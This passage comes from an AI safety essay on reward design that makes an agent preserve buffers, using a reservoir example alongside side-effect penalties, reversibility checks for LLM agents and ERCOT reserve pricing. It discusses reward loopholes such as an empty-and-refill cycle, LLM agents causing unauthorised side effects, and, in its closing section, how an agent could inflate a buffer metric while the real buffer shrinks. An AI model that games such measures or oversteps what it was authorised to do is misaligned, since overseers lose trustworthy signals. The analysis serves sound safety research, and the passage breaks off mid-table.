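| Commit today to selling next month | 10 |
| Commit today to keeping the water for the town | 0.2 × 40 = 8 |
| Wait, and decide after learning about the wells | 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 |

If the town had to commit today, it would sell today. Waiting is better because it lets the town choose based on what it learns. Waiting to decide is worth 16, and the better of the two commitments that keep the water for now is worth 10, so the option value is 6. The town has a reason to wait only because it can't undo the sale. If it could buy the water back next month for 10, its best plan would be to sell today and buy the water back only if the wells failed, a plan worth 18.

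An agent that doesn't yet know its true objective is in a similar position. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes side effects as a problem in a game where the agent starts acting before a human tells it the objective. The agent does best by maximising its expected performance over the objectives it might plausibly receive. As a simpler substitute, most practical methods measure how much the agent can still do.

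### Three ways to measure lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the general form as

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the current state deviates from a baseline, such as the starting state, and β is the weight of the penalty. A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that could never do anything irreversible could not make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. With a penalty, it can break the eggs if the omelette is worth enough.

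Two of the three measures use reachability, which is how surely and how quickly the agent can get from one state to another:

R(x → y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ under any policy

Here N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 1, speed doesn't matter and R is simply the probability of ever reaching y. The three measures are:

- Unreachability is 1 − R(current → baseline), so it depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline.
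- Relative reachability is the average, over all states y, of max(R(baseline → y) − R(current → y), 0). It counts every state that has become harder to reach.
- The attainable utility measure is the average, over a chosen set of goals g, of |V_g(baseline) − V_g(current)|. V_g is the most reward the agent could collect from a state if it pursued goal g instead of its task.

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in several small grid worlds. In one, called Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest path and push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take the safe path, which is slightly longer, and push it to the right. It earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The researchers trained agents that store their estimates in a table, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored the agents on a scale where 0 means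 the box ends up in the corner and 1 means the agent takes the safe path. Agents trained with the unreachability penalty scored 0, the same as agents with no penalty. Those trained with relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1.

Unreachability failed because neither path leads back to the exact starting state. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box. Both paths incur the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent takes the shorter one. Relative reachability distinguishes the paths because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable. Similarly, if a reservoir's spare pump broke beyond repair, unreachability would be 1 at every water level, so the agent could drain the water without further penalty.

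For each successful penalty, however, the researchers chose the weight β that gave the best performance on a hidden score for safe behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable weight exists, but overseers could not find it this way without already knowing what safe behaviour looks like.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed the attainable utility measure into a training method called attainable utility preservation. At each step, the agent compares its chosen action with doing nothing:

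penalty = β × Σ |Q_g(action) − Q_g(nothing)| / Σ Q_g(nothing)

where Q_g is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal g after that choice. The sums run over a set of auxiliary goals, and dividing by the second sum makes the penalty independent of the units in which the goals pay.

Surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner in a version of Box. Turner and colleagues suggest that the ability to pursue one goal tends to correlate with the ability to pursue others, so an action that harms the true objective usually harms some random goals as well. The weight β still mattered, because finishing the task ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal worthless. The agent therefore received 1 − β for finishing, and it never finished when β was above 1.

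Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried the method in SafeLife, a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. Any disturbance to green cells counted as a side effect, which the reward did not include. The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network that had learned to compress images of the grid into one number. The table compares the results with those of an agent trained by PPO without a penalty.

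| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | higher |
| Create cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |

These results were for the environments the agents had trained in. When every episode used a new environment, the method still caused fewer side effects than PPO. But it was sensitive to its settings. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which the researchers could not explain, and a large enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

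They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On two of the three tasks without random growth, this penalty led to even fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation, but the agent usually earned less reward. With random growth, the agent wandered and usually earned nothing. Attainable utility preservation left the agent freer because it only lightly penalized changes that were easy to reverse, such as moving a crate that it could later put back. This helps with crates, but draining a reserve that refills is also easy to reverse, so the penalty for it would probably be small too.

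### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want to use the same environment for something else afterwards. Their method gives the agent a bonus for being able to do an unknown next task:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ]

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ is the number of steps needed to complete it. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The researchers treated every possible state as an equally likely goal for the next task. If the only possible next task were to return to the starting state, the bonus would reward only reversibility.

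In Box, the agent with the future-task bonus avoided the side effect, while the agent with the reversibility reward caused one in every episode. But calculating the bonus exactly doesn't scale well. The calculation ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, where an agent using a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent without a bonus. In a world without randomness, a version of the bonus that leaves out tasks that would have become impossible anyway gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

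The method also has a better rule for setting β, which is to use the highest value that still lets the agent complete its task. Overseers can apply this rule without a hidden safety score, but only if the task has a definite end or a fixed target. If the reservoir agent's task is to sell as much as possible, any protection for the reserve reduces its task reward, so the rule would give a β too small to protect anything. If its task is to deliver 10 units a week, it can do that at any stock from 30 to 100, so the rule allows a large bonus.

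### Reversibility checks for language-model agents

Side effects remain common in language-model agents that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of all runs and 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the goal. An office network has too many possible states to list, so recent methods mostly judge one action at a time. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the structure of the attainable utility penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other models that review each proposed action.

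Before an agent acts, the system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the action could be undone. It searches for a series of tool calls that would reverse the action, and scores each step from 0 to 1 using weights that a person has set. A step that restores things exactly scores high, one that involves a cancellation fee scores lower, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The series gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

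Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Adding the check raised average task reward in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, four models gained 0.11 to 0.18, but the two that had done best without the check lost 0.07 and 0.12. Five of the six models lost reward on the retail tasks. Kang and colleagues point out that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the check prevented.

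Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility and cite relative reachability as a precedent. They count a change as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Whether an edit is reversible can therefore depend on whether someone has kept a backup. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file sometimes erased work that another person had added since.

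This kind of check can protect a backup, because an agent could not restore the only copy after deleting it. It is less suited to a reserve that shrinks gradually. If the agent can replace what it takes each time, the hundredth withdrawal may look as reversible as the first. Whoever writes the rules would have to add a limit on total withdrawals, which means deciding how much reserve to keep.

### Testing reachability on the reservoir

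We can test the measures on the original reservoir, which gains 10 units a week and can be refilled by stopping sales. Suppose the baseline is a stock of 80, there are no dry weeks, and we count only stocks of 30, 40 and so on up to 100. The table gives the penalty before it is multiplied by β.

| Current state | Unreachability, γᵣ = 1 | Unreachability, γᵣ = 0.9 | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 1 | Relative reachability, γᵣ = 0.9 |
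|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock 50 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Stock 30 | 0 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Supply has failed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Without discounting, the agent is penalised only for collapse. It can use up the whole reserve without penalty because the reservoir could always refill. If the agent's model includes a 1 per cent chance of a dry week, the probability of getting back to 80 from 30 falls to about 0.99, and the penalty for emptying the reserve becomes about 0.01. As with a collapse penalty, an agent whose model has no dry weeks still receives no penalty for emptying the reserve. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues estimated reachability with a method that assumed a world without randomness, which would leave out dry weeks.

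Undiscounted relative reachability is much better at protecting things that nobody can replace. Suppose the state also records whether one or two pumps work. Breaking the spare pump beyond repair makes half of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5, even though the water supply hasn't changed. If someone could buy a new pump, the penalty would be zero, however long the reservoir had to run without a spare.

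With discounting, the penalty grows as the stock falls, much as it would under a buffer term. The reachability of 80 from 50 is 0.9³, or 0.73, because refilling takes three weeks. With β = 29, relative reachability penalizes the agent by about 3 a week at a stock of 50, the same as the earlier buffer term of 0.1 a week per unit. But the penalty depends heavily on γᵣ. At 0.99, the value that Krakovna and colleagues used in their discounted tests, the penalty at 50 before multiplying by β is 0.012 instead of 0.10, so β would have to be about eight times larger to give the same protection.

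Discounted reachability also rewards fast recovery, which Holling called engineering resilience, rather than the ability to survive a large shock. Of the two reservoirs that illustrated his distinction, the one that could survive a loss of 60 units has an unreachability of 0.41 after losing 10 units. The one that could survive a loss of only 10 has an unreachability of 0.10 after the same loss.

The calculation also assumes that someone will follow the fastest refilling policy, which means cutting off the town for three weeks to get from 50 to 80. If the town must receive 8 units a week, refilling takes 15 weeks and reachability falls from 0.73 to 0.21. So a reserve can be recoverable in principle even if nobody is willing to do what recovery requires. *Learning to Undo* (2025) gives some evidence that carrying out the recovery matters. It combined estimates of reversibility with a mechanism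 that returned the agent to an earlier state, and this mechanism produced most of the safety gains in two simple environments. One of the estimates did harm when the agent used it without the mechanism.

### Which goals need the reserve?

Attainable utility depends on which goals overseers include. Suppose the stock is 70 before the week's inflow of 10. Doing nothing then leaves 80, and selling 30 units leaves 50. The table shows how this sale affects three possible auxiliary goals at γ = 0.99.

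| Auxiliary goal | Attainable at 80 | Attainable at 50 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the town with 10 units every week, for 1 a week | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Keep the stock at 70 or more for boats, for 1 a week | 100 | 98 | 2% |
| Deliver 50 units to firefighters next week, for a single payment of 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The loss doesn't lower attainable utility for supplying the town, the goal closest to the reservoir's purpose, because the inflow alone can meet that goal as long as nothing goes wrong. Only the firefighters' goal requires a large reserve at short notice. Including it protects the water even if the agent's model contains no dry weeks or fires, because the agent must be able to deliver the water whether or not it expects a request. Attainable utility can therefore correct an error that reachability can't, but only if someone includes a goal like this.

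Random goals are unlikely to do the same job. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a reversible change can matter. If the agent can be sure of getting from one state to another in k₁ steps and back in k₂, then for any goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step depending on the state,

change in attainable utility ≤ (1 − γ^max(k₁, k₂)) / (1 − γ)

The reservoir can fall from 80 to 50 in one week and refill in three, so a goal's attainable utility changes by at most 2.97, while a goal can be worth up to 100. Adding more random goals doesn't raise this limit. In SafeLife the method had larger changes to detect, because many of the patterns the agent could destroy did not grow back on their own.

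How overseers combine the goals matters as much as which goals they choose. If they add up the losses and divide by the total attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues do, the three goals give a penalty of about 0.015 before it is multiplied by the weight β. If they average the three percentage losses instead, the penalty is 0.34. To outweigh the 30 that the agent earns from the sale, β would have to be about 2,000 in the first case and 88 in the second. The weights in relative reachability have a similar effect. The discounted penalty at a stock of 50 is 0.27 if all the weight is on a stock of 80, but zero if all the weight is on stocks of 60 or less. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback.

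Newer methods still involve this choice. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) assigns hand-set penalties of 0, 1 and 4 to tools of low, medium and high risk, so that an agent doesn't prefer one irreversible action to a short series of reversible ones. By these penalties alone, three reversible changes are better than one irreversible action, but five are worse. If the high-risk penalty were 6 instead of 4, five would also be better.

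Attainable utility preservation can also discourage an agent from building a reserve. Suppose doing nothing would leave the stock at 50, and the agent could bring in 30 units from a neighbouring river. The firefighters' goal would become attainable, and the agent would receive the same penalty for gaining this ability as for losing it. It would receive no penalty for letting rain fill the reservoir, because that also happens when it does nothing. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses partly because a more capable agent may be harder to correct. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only harmful changes, which removes this obstacle but still gives the agent no reason to build a reserve.

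The future-task bonus does reward keeping reserves if it has no baseline. With γ at 0.9 and the same eight stocks as possible goals, it rewards an average reachability of 0.71 at a stock of 30, 0.81 at 50 and 0.90 at 80. The average rises only to 0.91 at 90 and stays there at 100, because a nearly full reservoir can already reach most stocks within a week. But this result also depends on treating all eight stocks as equally likely goals. If the next task were certain to need a stock of 30, the bonus would be highest when the reserve was empty.

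Overseers can make any of these measures protect a reserve by including a state or goal that requires the reserve and giving that state or goal enough weight. They then have to decide which emergencies the reserve is for and how much each one matters, just as they would if they designed a buffer term.

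## What form should a reward for preserved buffer take?

A payment of 0.1 a week for each stored unit makes the reservoir agent fill the reservoir and keep it full. With a payment of 0.009, it would sell everything above the threshold. To get a stock in between, overseers have to make the payment for each extra unit depend on how much the reservoir already holds.

### Four shapes and the stocks they produce

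Suppose the agent has a unit of water that it could sell now at price p. If it keeps the unit for a week, it receives an extra buffer payment and can then sell the unit for γp in present value. With b(s) as the weekly payment at a stock of s, the agent keeps the unit if

b(s) − b(s − 1) ≥ (1 − γ) × p

At γ = 0.99 and a price of 1, each unit must therefore add at least 0.01 a week. The table applies this rule to the original reservoir, with steady inflow and a threshold of 30. In a concave term, each extra unit adds less than the one before.

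| Shape | Weekly payment | Stock the agent holds | The same, if the price of water doubles for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.1 for each unit above 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Concave | 0.1 × √(stock − 30) | 55 | 36 |
| Flat above a target | 0.1 for each unit above 30, up to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Target band | none from 50 to 70; minus 0.1 for each unit outside | 50 | 50 |

Under the linear term, either every unit is worth keeping or none is. The flat-topped term lets overseers choose the level directly. The agent holds 60 units until the price of water passes 10, then sells down to 30. Under the concave term, the agent sells gradually more as the price rises, which is good if the price doubles because people are short of water, but bad if it doubles because a rich buyer wants to fill swimming pools.

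With a target band, the agent settles at the bottom edge for the same reason that it settled on a floor. It gets no extra reward for staying in the middle. Overseers who want a buffer of 60 units have to set the lower edge at 60.

The band's upper edge matters only when sales don't keep the stock down. If customers bought just 5 units a week, an agent with the flat-topped term would let the reservoir fill, while one with the band would dump water to stay at 70. Dumping makes sense if the empty space is itself a buffer against floods. Otherwise, the penalty for excess makes the agent waste water.

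### Paying for levels and paying for changes

Overseers could instead pay the agent w for every unit by which the stock rises in a week and charge it w for every unit by which it falls. This looks like a reward for building reserves, but most of it cancels out over time. If sₜ is the stock at the start of week t, the total is

w(s₁ − s₀) + γw(s₂ − s₁) + γ²w(s₃ − s₂) + …

= −w × s₀ + (1 − γ)w × (s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …)

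The first part depends only on the starting stock, which the agent can't change. The second part rewards the level of the stock at a rate of (1 − γ)w a week. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.1 for changes is equivalent to a weekly reward of 0.001 for levels, a tenth of what the agent needs to keep a unit. The agent sells the reserve because it gains 1 for each unit sold and loses 0.1 once.

If w is at least as high as the price of water, the agent keeps the reserve whatever its discount factor γ. Setting w this high helps when overseers don't know γ, but it also makes the agent fill the reservoir completely, as the linear term does.

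The penalty for decreases in the stock is essential. If the agent received 0.2 for each unit of increase and lost nothing for decreases, it would do best to empty the reservoir in one week, refill it over the next seven and start again. Over eight weeks it would earn 80 from sales and 14 from refilling, an average of 11.75 a week, compared with 10 for keeping the stock steady.

### Why potential-based shaping cannot protect a buffer

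Reinforcement learning researchers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, a practice called reward shaping. The safest kind is potential-based shaping, which adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition never changes which policy is best. When the payments are added up with discounting, every term cancels except −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy.

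Suppose the potential Φ equals the stock of water, and the reservoir starts at 90 units. An agent that keeps it there loses 0.9 a week in shaping payments. One that immediately sells 60 units loses 60.3 in the first week and 0.3 each week after. Both discounted losses total 90, so the shaping payments give the agent no new reason to keep the water, even if the potential is multiplied by a thousand.

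Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't receive them but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Shaping could therefore help an agent learn sooner that a low stock is dangerous, if a low stock already leads to worse outcomes under its objective, but it can't add a preference for reserves that the objective lacks.

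Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based may change the best policy, unless it only rescales the original reward. A buffer term is meant to change the best policy, so overseers have to give up the guarantee that it stays the same. They also have to watch for loopholes like the cycle of emptying and refilling, since Ng and colleagues traced several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that were not potential-based.

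### The price of a spare megawatt

Power markets have long paid for a buffer. A grid needs operating reserves, which are generators and batteries that can supply more power within minutes or an hour. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, began pricing them with an operating reserve demand curve in June 2014. King's *Evolution and Value of the ERCOT Operating Reserve Demand Curve* illustrates the earlier pricing problem with 2 February 2011, when operators were disconnecting customers until after 1 p.m. but the market price was at its cap for only part of that time.

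ERCOT (2024) sets out the principle in its biennial report on the curve:

value of one more megawatt of reserve = probability of lost load × value of lost load

ERCOT used past differences between the reserves forecast an hour ahead and those actually available to estimate the probability that reserves would fall below a minimum of 3,000 MW. From 2022, it set the value of lost load, meaning demand that operators have to cut off, at $5,000 per megawatt-hour.

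To see the shape of the curve, suppose that forecast errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW.

| Reserves | Chance of falling below 3,000 MW | Value of one more megawatt for an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 MW | 0.13% | $7 |
| 5,000 MW | 2.3% | $114 |
| 4,000 MW | 16% | $793 |

The price should rise to the full $5,000 at the minimum. The total value of the reserve is therefore concave, and its shape depends on two estimates rather than the designer's preference. Fast reserves earned more than slow ones because only the fast ones could help in the first half-hour.

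Both estimates involve a lot of judgement. The value of lost load was tied to the cap on market offers, so it fell from $9,000 to $2,000 after Winter Storm Uri and then rose to $5,000 for regulatory reasons, not because the harm from blackouts had changed. According to ERCOT (2023), an earlier ERCOT study tried values from $5,000 to $30,000 when assessing how much generating capacity Texas should have. ERCOT also shifted the error distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation in 2019 and again in 2020 to raise prices, and in 2022 it raised the minimum from 2,000 to 3,000 MW. In the example, the 2022 change alone would have raised the price at 5,000 MW of reserves from $7 to $114.

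A large error in the estimated cost of a blackout can change the size of the reserve less than a smaller error in the estimated size of shocks. Suppose a generator needs $114 to stay available, so that reserves settle at 5,000 MW when the value of lost load is $5,000 and forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. Raising the value of lost load sixfold, to $30,000, would increase reserves to about 5,670 MW. Raising the standard deviation by 50 per cent, to 1,500 MW, would increase them to 6,000 MW. This sensitivity to the size of shocks is a problem for a buffer meant to cover shocks that nobody has listed.

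### Did the curve increase reserves?

The curve's effect on reserves is hard to separate from other changes in the market. The average payment for on-line reserves fell from $5.18 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $0.92 in 2023 and $0.23 in the first nine months of 2024. ERCOT credits the curve with encouraging reserves when they are most needed, but reports that other factors had more influence on the market in this period, including new solar plants and batteries, cheaper gas, and a new reserve service it began buying in June 2023. *Storage in ERCOT 2024 Analysis* (2024), from the industry association ACP, counts 23 hours in 2023 when a measure of quickly available reserves was below 5,000 MW and four in 2024, and attributes the improvement to batteries.

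A scarcity price should be close to zero when reserves are plentiful, whether or not the price helped to create them, so low payments don't show that the curve failed. In November 2023, ERCOT added minimum payments of $10 when on-line reserves were at or below 7,000 MW and $20 at or below 6,500 MW, to encourage existing plants to stay in the market. These minimums rarely affected prices, partly because reserves were usually above 7,000 MW.

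In December 2025, ERCOT's grid moved to real-time co-optimisation, in which the market software decides jointly which plants should generate and which should stand in reserve (ERCOT, 2025). ERCOT replaced its single reserve demand curve with separate curves for four kinds of reserve, designed to reproduce its past prices as closely as possible. The market no longer calculates a separate scarcity payment, because the energy price now includes the shortage value (Potomac Economics, *ERCOT IMM Monthly Reports to PUCT*, 2026). An early presentation, ESIG's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries* (2026), describes fewer binding transmission constraints after the change, which is evidence of better use of the network but not of larger reserves.

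### Adapting the formula to collapse

Overseers can use the same principle for an AI agent, with their own estimate of the danger in place of the agent's. But they have to change the formula, because a grid that is one megawatt short can disconnect one megawatt of customers, while a reservoir that is one unit short loses its whole supply. The value of a unit is then

probability that this unit prevents collapse × cost of collapse

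For example, the overseers may expect a sudden loss once in 1,000 weeks, equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 50. Each of the first 50 units above the threshold then has a 1 in 50,000 chance per week of being the one that prevents collapse. If collapse costs 1,000, each of these units is worth 0.02 a week, twice what a patient agent needs to keep it, so the agent holds 80 units. If collapse cost only 400, the payment would be 0.008 and the agent would sell the whole reserve. An agent that already allows for such losses would count the danger twice and hold somewhat too much.

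### Training agents on resilience

Researchers have trained agents on several rewards of this general type, mostly for infrastructure. Liang, Chinesta and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience-Based Post Disaster Recovery Optimization for Infrastructure System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded fast recovery. Their agent chose which part of an electrical substation to repair next after an earthquake. They measured the damage by "lack of resilience":

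LoR = ∫ (F₀ − F(t)) dt

where F₀ is normal performance and F(t) is performance at time t, from the disaster until full recovery. Suppose a substation is working at 30 per cent. One repair adds 40 points and takes four days, while another adds 30 points and takes two. Doing the longer repair first gives an LoR of 70 × 4 + 30 × 2 = 340. Doing the shorter one first gives 70 × 2 + 40 × 4 = 300, which is better because it restores more performance per day.

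Liang and colleagues rewarded the agent for improvement in performance per unit of recovery time, and they report a proof that this is equivalent to minimising LoR. They trained the agent starting from the worst possible damage, which helped it handle other damage better than training on random cases. They compared its repair plans with those from exhaustive search or a genetic algorithm, and report better results with less computation than the baseline methods.

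The reward suits an agent that starts work only after the earthquake, but it gives no credit for buying spare transformers beforehand. An agent that also controlled maintenance could even earn more reward from damage, since every breakdown would create new improvements to reward, much as the reservoir agent earned reward by emptying and refilling the reservoir.

A traffic experiment comes nearer to rewarding spare capacity in advance. In *Antifragile perimeter control*, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to limit the flow of cars between a city centre and the surrounding area. The basic reward was for completed trips, and they added a term based on redundancy, how fast traffic was changing, and whether that change was speeding up. In simulation, the agent performed up to 27.6 per cent better than the baselines as disruptions to demand grew, and up to 41.9 per cent better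 as disruptions to road capacity grew. These gains come from the whole design, so they don't show how much the redundancy part contributed.

### Learning the measure from experts

When nobody can write down a good measure of resilience, an agent might infer one from what skilled operators do. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm searches for a reward that would explain the operators' actions. *ARM-IRL* (Sahu, Venkataramanan and Macwan, 2025) applied it to three simulated tasks: rerouting data around routers under attack, switching power lines to restore critical customers after one to three lines had failed, and doing both at once. The researchers wanted a single measure that could adapt to changing conditions, and they judged the resulting policies partly by the number of steps needed to reach the goal.

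Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may not act optimally, that a learned measure is hard to interpret, and that the problem is underdefined because many rewards can explain the same actions. Potential-based shaping is one reason for this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), which generalises the 1999 result, explains that adding a potential-based shaping term leaves the best policies unchanged, so records of optimal behaviour cannot show whether the reward includes one.

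A more practical difficulty for buffers is that routine records can fit two different rewards equally well. An operator that keeps the reservoir at 60 units every week could have a flat-topped reward with a target of 60, or a concave reward for which the benefit of one more unit equals its price at 60. If the price of water doubled, an operator with the first reward would still hold 60 units, while one with the second would go down to 38. Overseers need records from shortages or periods of high prices to tell the two apart, and a well-run system has few such records.

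### Targets with an upper limit

Living things need enough of many things and too much of almost none. Biologists call the process that keeps body temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range homeostasis. Pihlakas, in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes objectives of the same kind:

reward = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − targetᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the current value of need i and wᵢ is its weight. Both shortage and excess lower the reward, and large deviations count much more than small ones. Pihlakas argues that such an agent would have less reason to go to extremes, because it can reach its targets and then rest.

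The agent falls slightly short of its target if it also earns money from sales. With a target of 60 and a weight of 0.001, the reservoir agent settles at 55, where the reward for keeping the last unit is exactly 0.01 a week, the minimum that makes the unit worth holding. With a weight of 0.01, it would settle at 59.5.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether the language models Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could follow objectives like these in four simple text tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each. At every step, the model received the current values and its reward, and chose how much to consume.

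- In the sustainability task, the models harvested a renewable resource. According to Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, one model let the resource grow to its maximum and then took too little, while the other took too much and slowed its regrowth. Neither used it up completely.
- With a single value to keep near a target, both models mostly succeeded.
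- With two independent values, both often pushed one of them far beyond its target. One model took larger and larger amounts at each step. Sometimes a model stopped correcting the other value altogether.
- With two goods that brought diminishing returns, both models often pursued one and ignored the other. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, though some failures remained.

The models usually began to fail after a period of good performance, long before their context windows were full. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the models drift into copying their own recent actions, or that their training combined different goals linearly, which favours concentrating on one. They did not test these explanations.

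Both models are small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The tests are also weak evidence about training, because the models only read their rewards and weren't trained on them with reinforcement learning. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about describing a buffer to a language model and relying on it to keep the balance. The models could hold one value steady, but a real system usually has several buffers.

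### A buffer term or a floor?

A floor is simpler than any of these rewards, so overseers might ask whether it is enough. The next table compares a floor at 40 with the concave term from the first table. In each row, one thing differs from what the overseers expected.

| What differs | Floor at 40 | Concave term | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| The price of water doubles for good | 40 | 36 | 40 |
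| The agent's γ is 0.85 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Supply really fails below 45 | supply fails | 55 | 55 |

To set a floor, overseers need to know roughly where the threshold is and how large the shocks may be, but not the price of water or how patient the agent is. With the concave term, they do need to know price and patience, because the agent's stock depends heavily on both, but they may still have some margin left if they misplace the threshold by a few units.

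The last row overstates the concave term's advantage, since a floor at 60 would also have saved the supply. But if the overseers set the concave payment 10 per cent too low, the agent holds 50 units instead of 55, whereas a floor one unit below the true threshold can lead to the loss of the whole supply. However, none of the four buffer terms in the first table restrains an agent whose γ is 0.85.

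Each method makes up for weaknesses in the other, so overseers should normally use both, with the floor as a backstop and the buffer term to keep the agent above it. ERCOT similarly sets minimum quantities of reserve alongside its prices. For 2026, ERCOT (2025) recommended sizing two of its reserve services so that operating reserves would be expected to fall below 3,000 MW, or a higher limit in some hours, only once in ten years. A strict floor still needs an exception for emergencies, or the agent may have to refuse water to firefighters.

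### Several buffers that cannot replace each other

The reservoir needs water, a spare pump and a way to restore its inflow. Suppose overseers score each from 0 to 1, and the agent can choose between two plans. The lopsided plan scores 1 on water, 1 on pumps and 0.1 on recovery, while the balanced plan scores 0.5 on all three.

| Way of combining the scores | Lopsided plan | Balanced plan | Agent chooses |
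|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 1.5 | lopsided |
| Sum of square roots | 2.32 | 2.12 | lopsided |
| Minus the squared shortfalls from 1 | −0.81 | −0.75 | balanced |
| Product | 0.10 | 0.125 | balanced |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.5 | balanced |

If the reward is the sum of the buffer scores, the agent can give up nearly all recovery capacity in exchange for more water. Making the reward for each buffer concave weakens this incentive but doesn't always remove it. Basing the reward on the lowest score protects the buffers most strongly and suits buffers that work only together. Pihlakas and colleagues plan a test based on the economist's example of left and right shoes, where a second right shoe is almost worthless without another left one.

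If the reward depended only on the lowest score and a landslide left the recovery score stuck at 0.1, the agent would get no extra reward for keeping the other scores above 0.1, and would sell the water and the spare pump down to that level. With squared shortfalls, it would still have a reason to preserve them. But if it could raise the recovery score a little by using a lot of resources, it might neglect everything else to do so. Pihlakas notes more generally that some targets become impossible to reach without sacrificing all the others, and that someone then has to decide which ones to abandon.

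Some buffers are interchangeable. Two tanks that feed the same pipe should count as one store of water, since a minimum for each tank would only make the agent pump water back and forth. Overseers can add up buffers that serve the same purpose and set a separate floor for each purpose. In the example, a floor of 0.3 on every score would rule out the lopsided plan, and the agent could then use the sum of square roots to choose among the remaining plans.

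Setting a separate reward for each buffer also lets overseers decide which one the agent should use first. King describes how ERCOT's new curves do this for its four kinds of reserve by setting lower prices for the two slower kinds, so the market uses them up before it exhausts the two fast ones that keep the grid's frequency stable. For the reservoir, a high reward for the last working spare pump and a lower one for water above 60 units would have the same effect, as long as the pump on the list works.

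## How could an agent score well on a buffer measure while the real buffer shrinks?

A buffer term rewards a number, such as a gauge reading or a count of spare pumps, and an agent can often raise that number without adding to the buffer. A faulty gauge may read too low as easily as too high, but the errors an agent causes mostly raise its score, because training reinforces whatever earned more reward.

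### Parts of the buffer that the reward leaves out

An agent can deplete a buffer without falsifying anything if the reward covers only part of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose reward counts only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, and the reward rises whenever a counted feature does. The paper proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every uncounted feature is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature, so the optimisation would not have settled yet.

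Suppose the overseers reward the agent for stored water but not for the crew that clears blocked channels. One budget pays for both, and each worker costs as much as one unit of storage. A crew of n workers needs 100/n weeks to restore the inflow. The last column of the table uses the same shocks as the earlier resilience score. Each shock combines a loss of 0 to 80 units with a lasting inflow cut of 0 to 5 units a week.

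| Workers | Stock | Weekly buffer payment | Chance of recovering from a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
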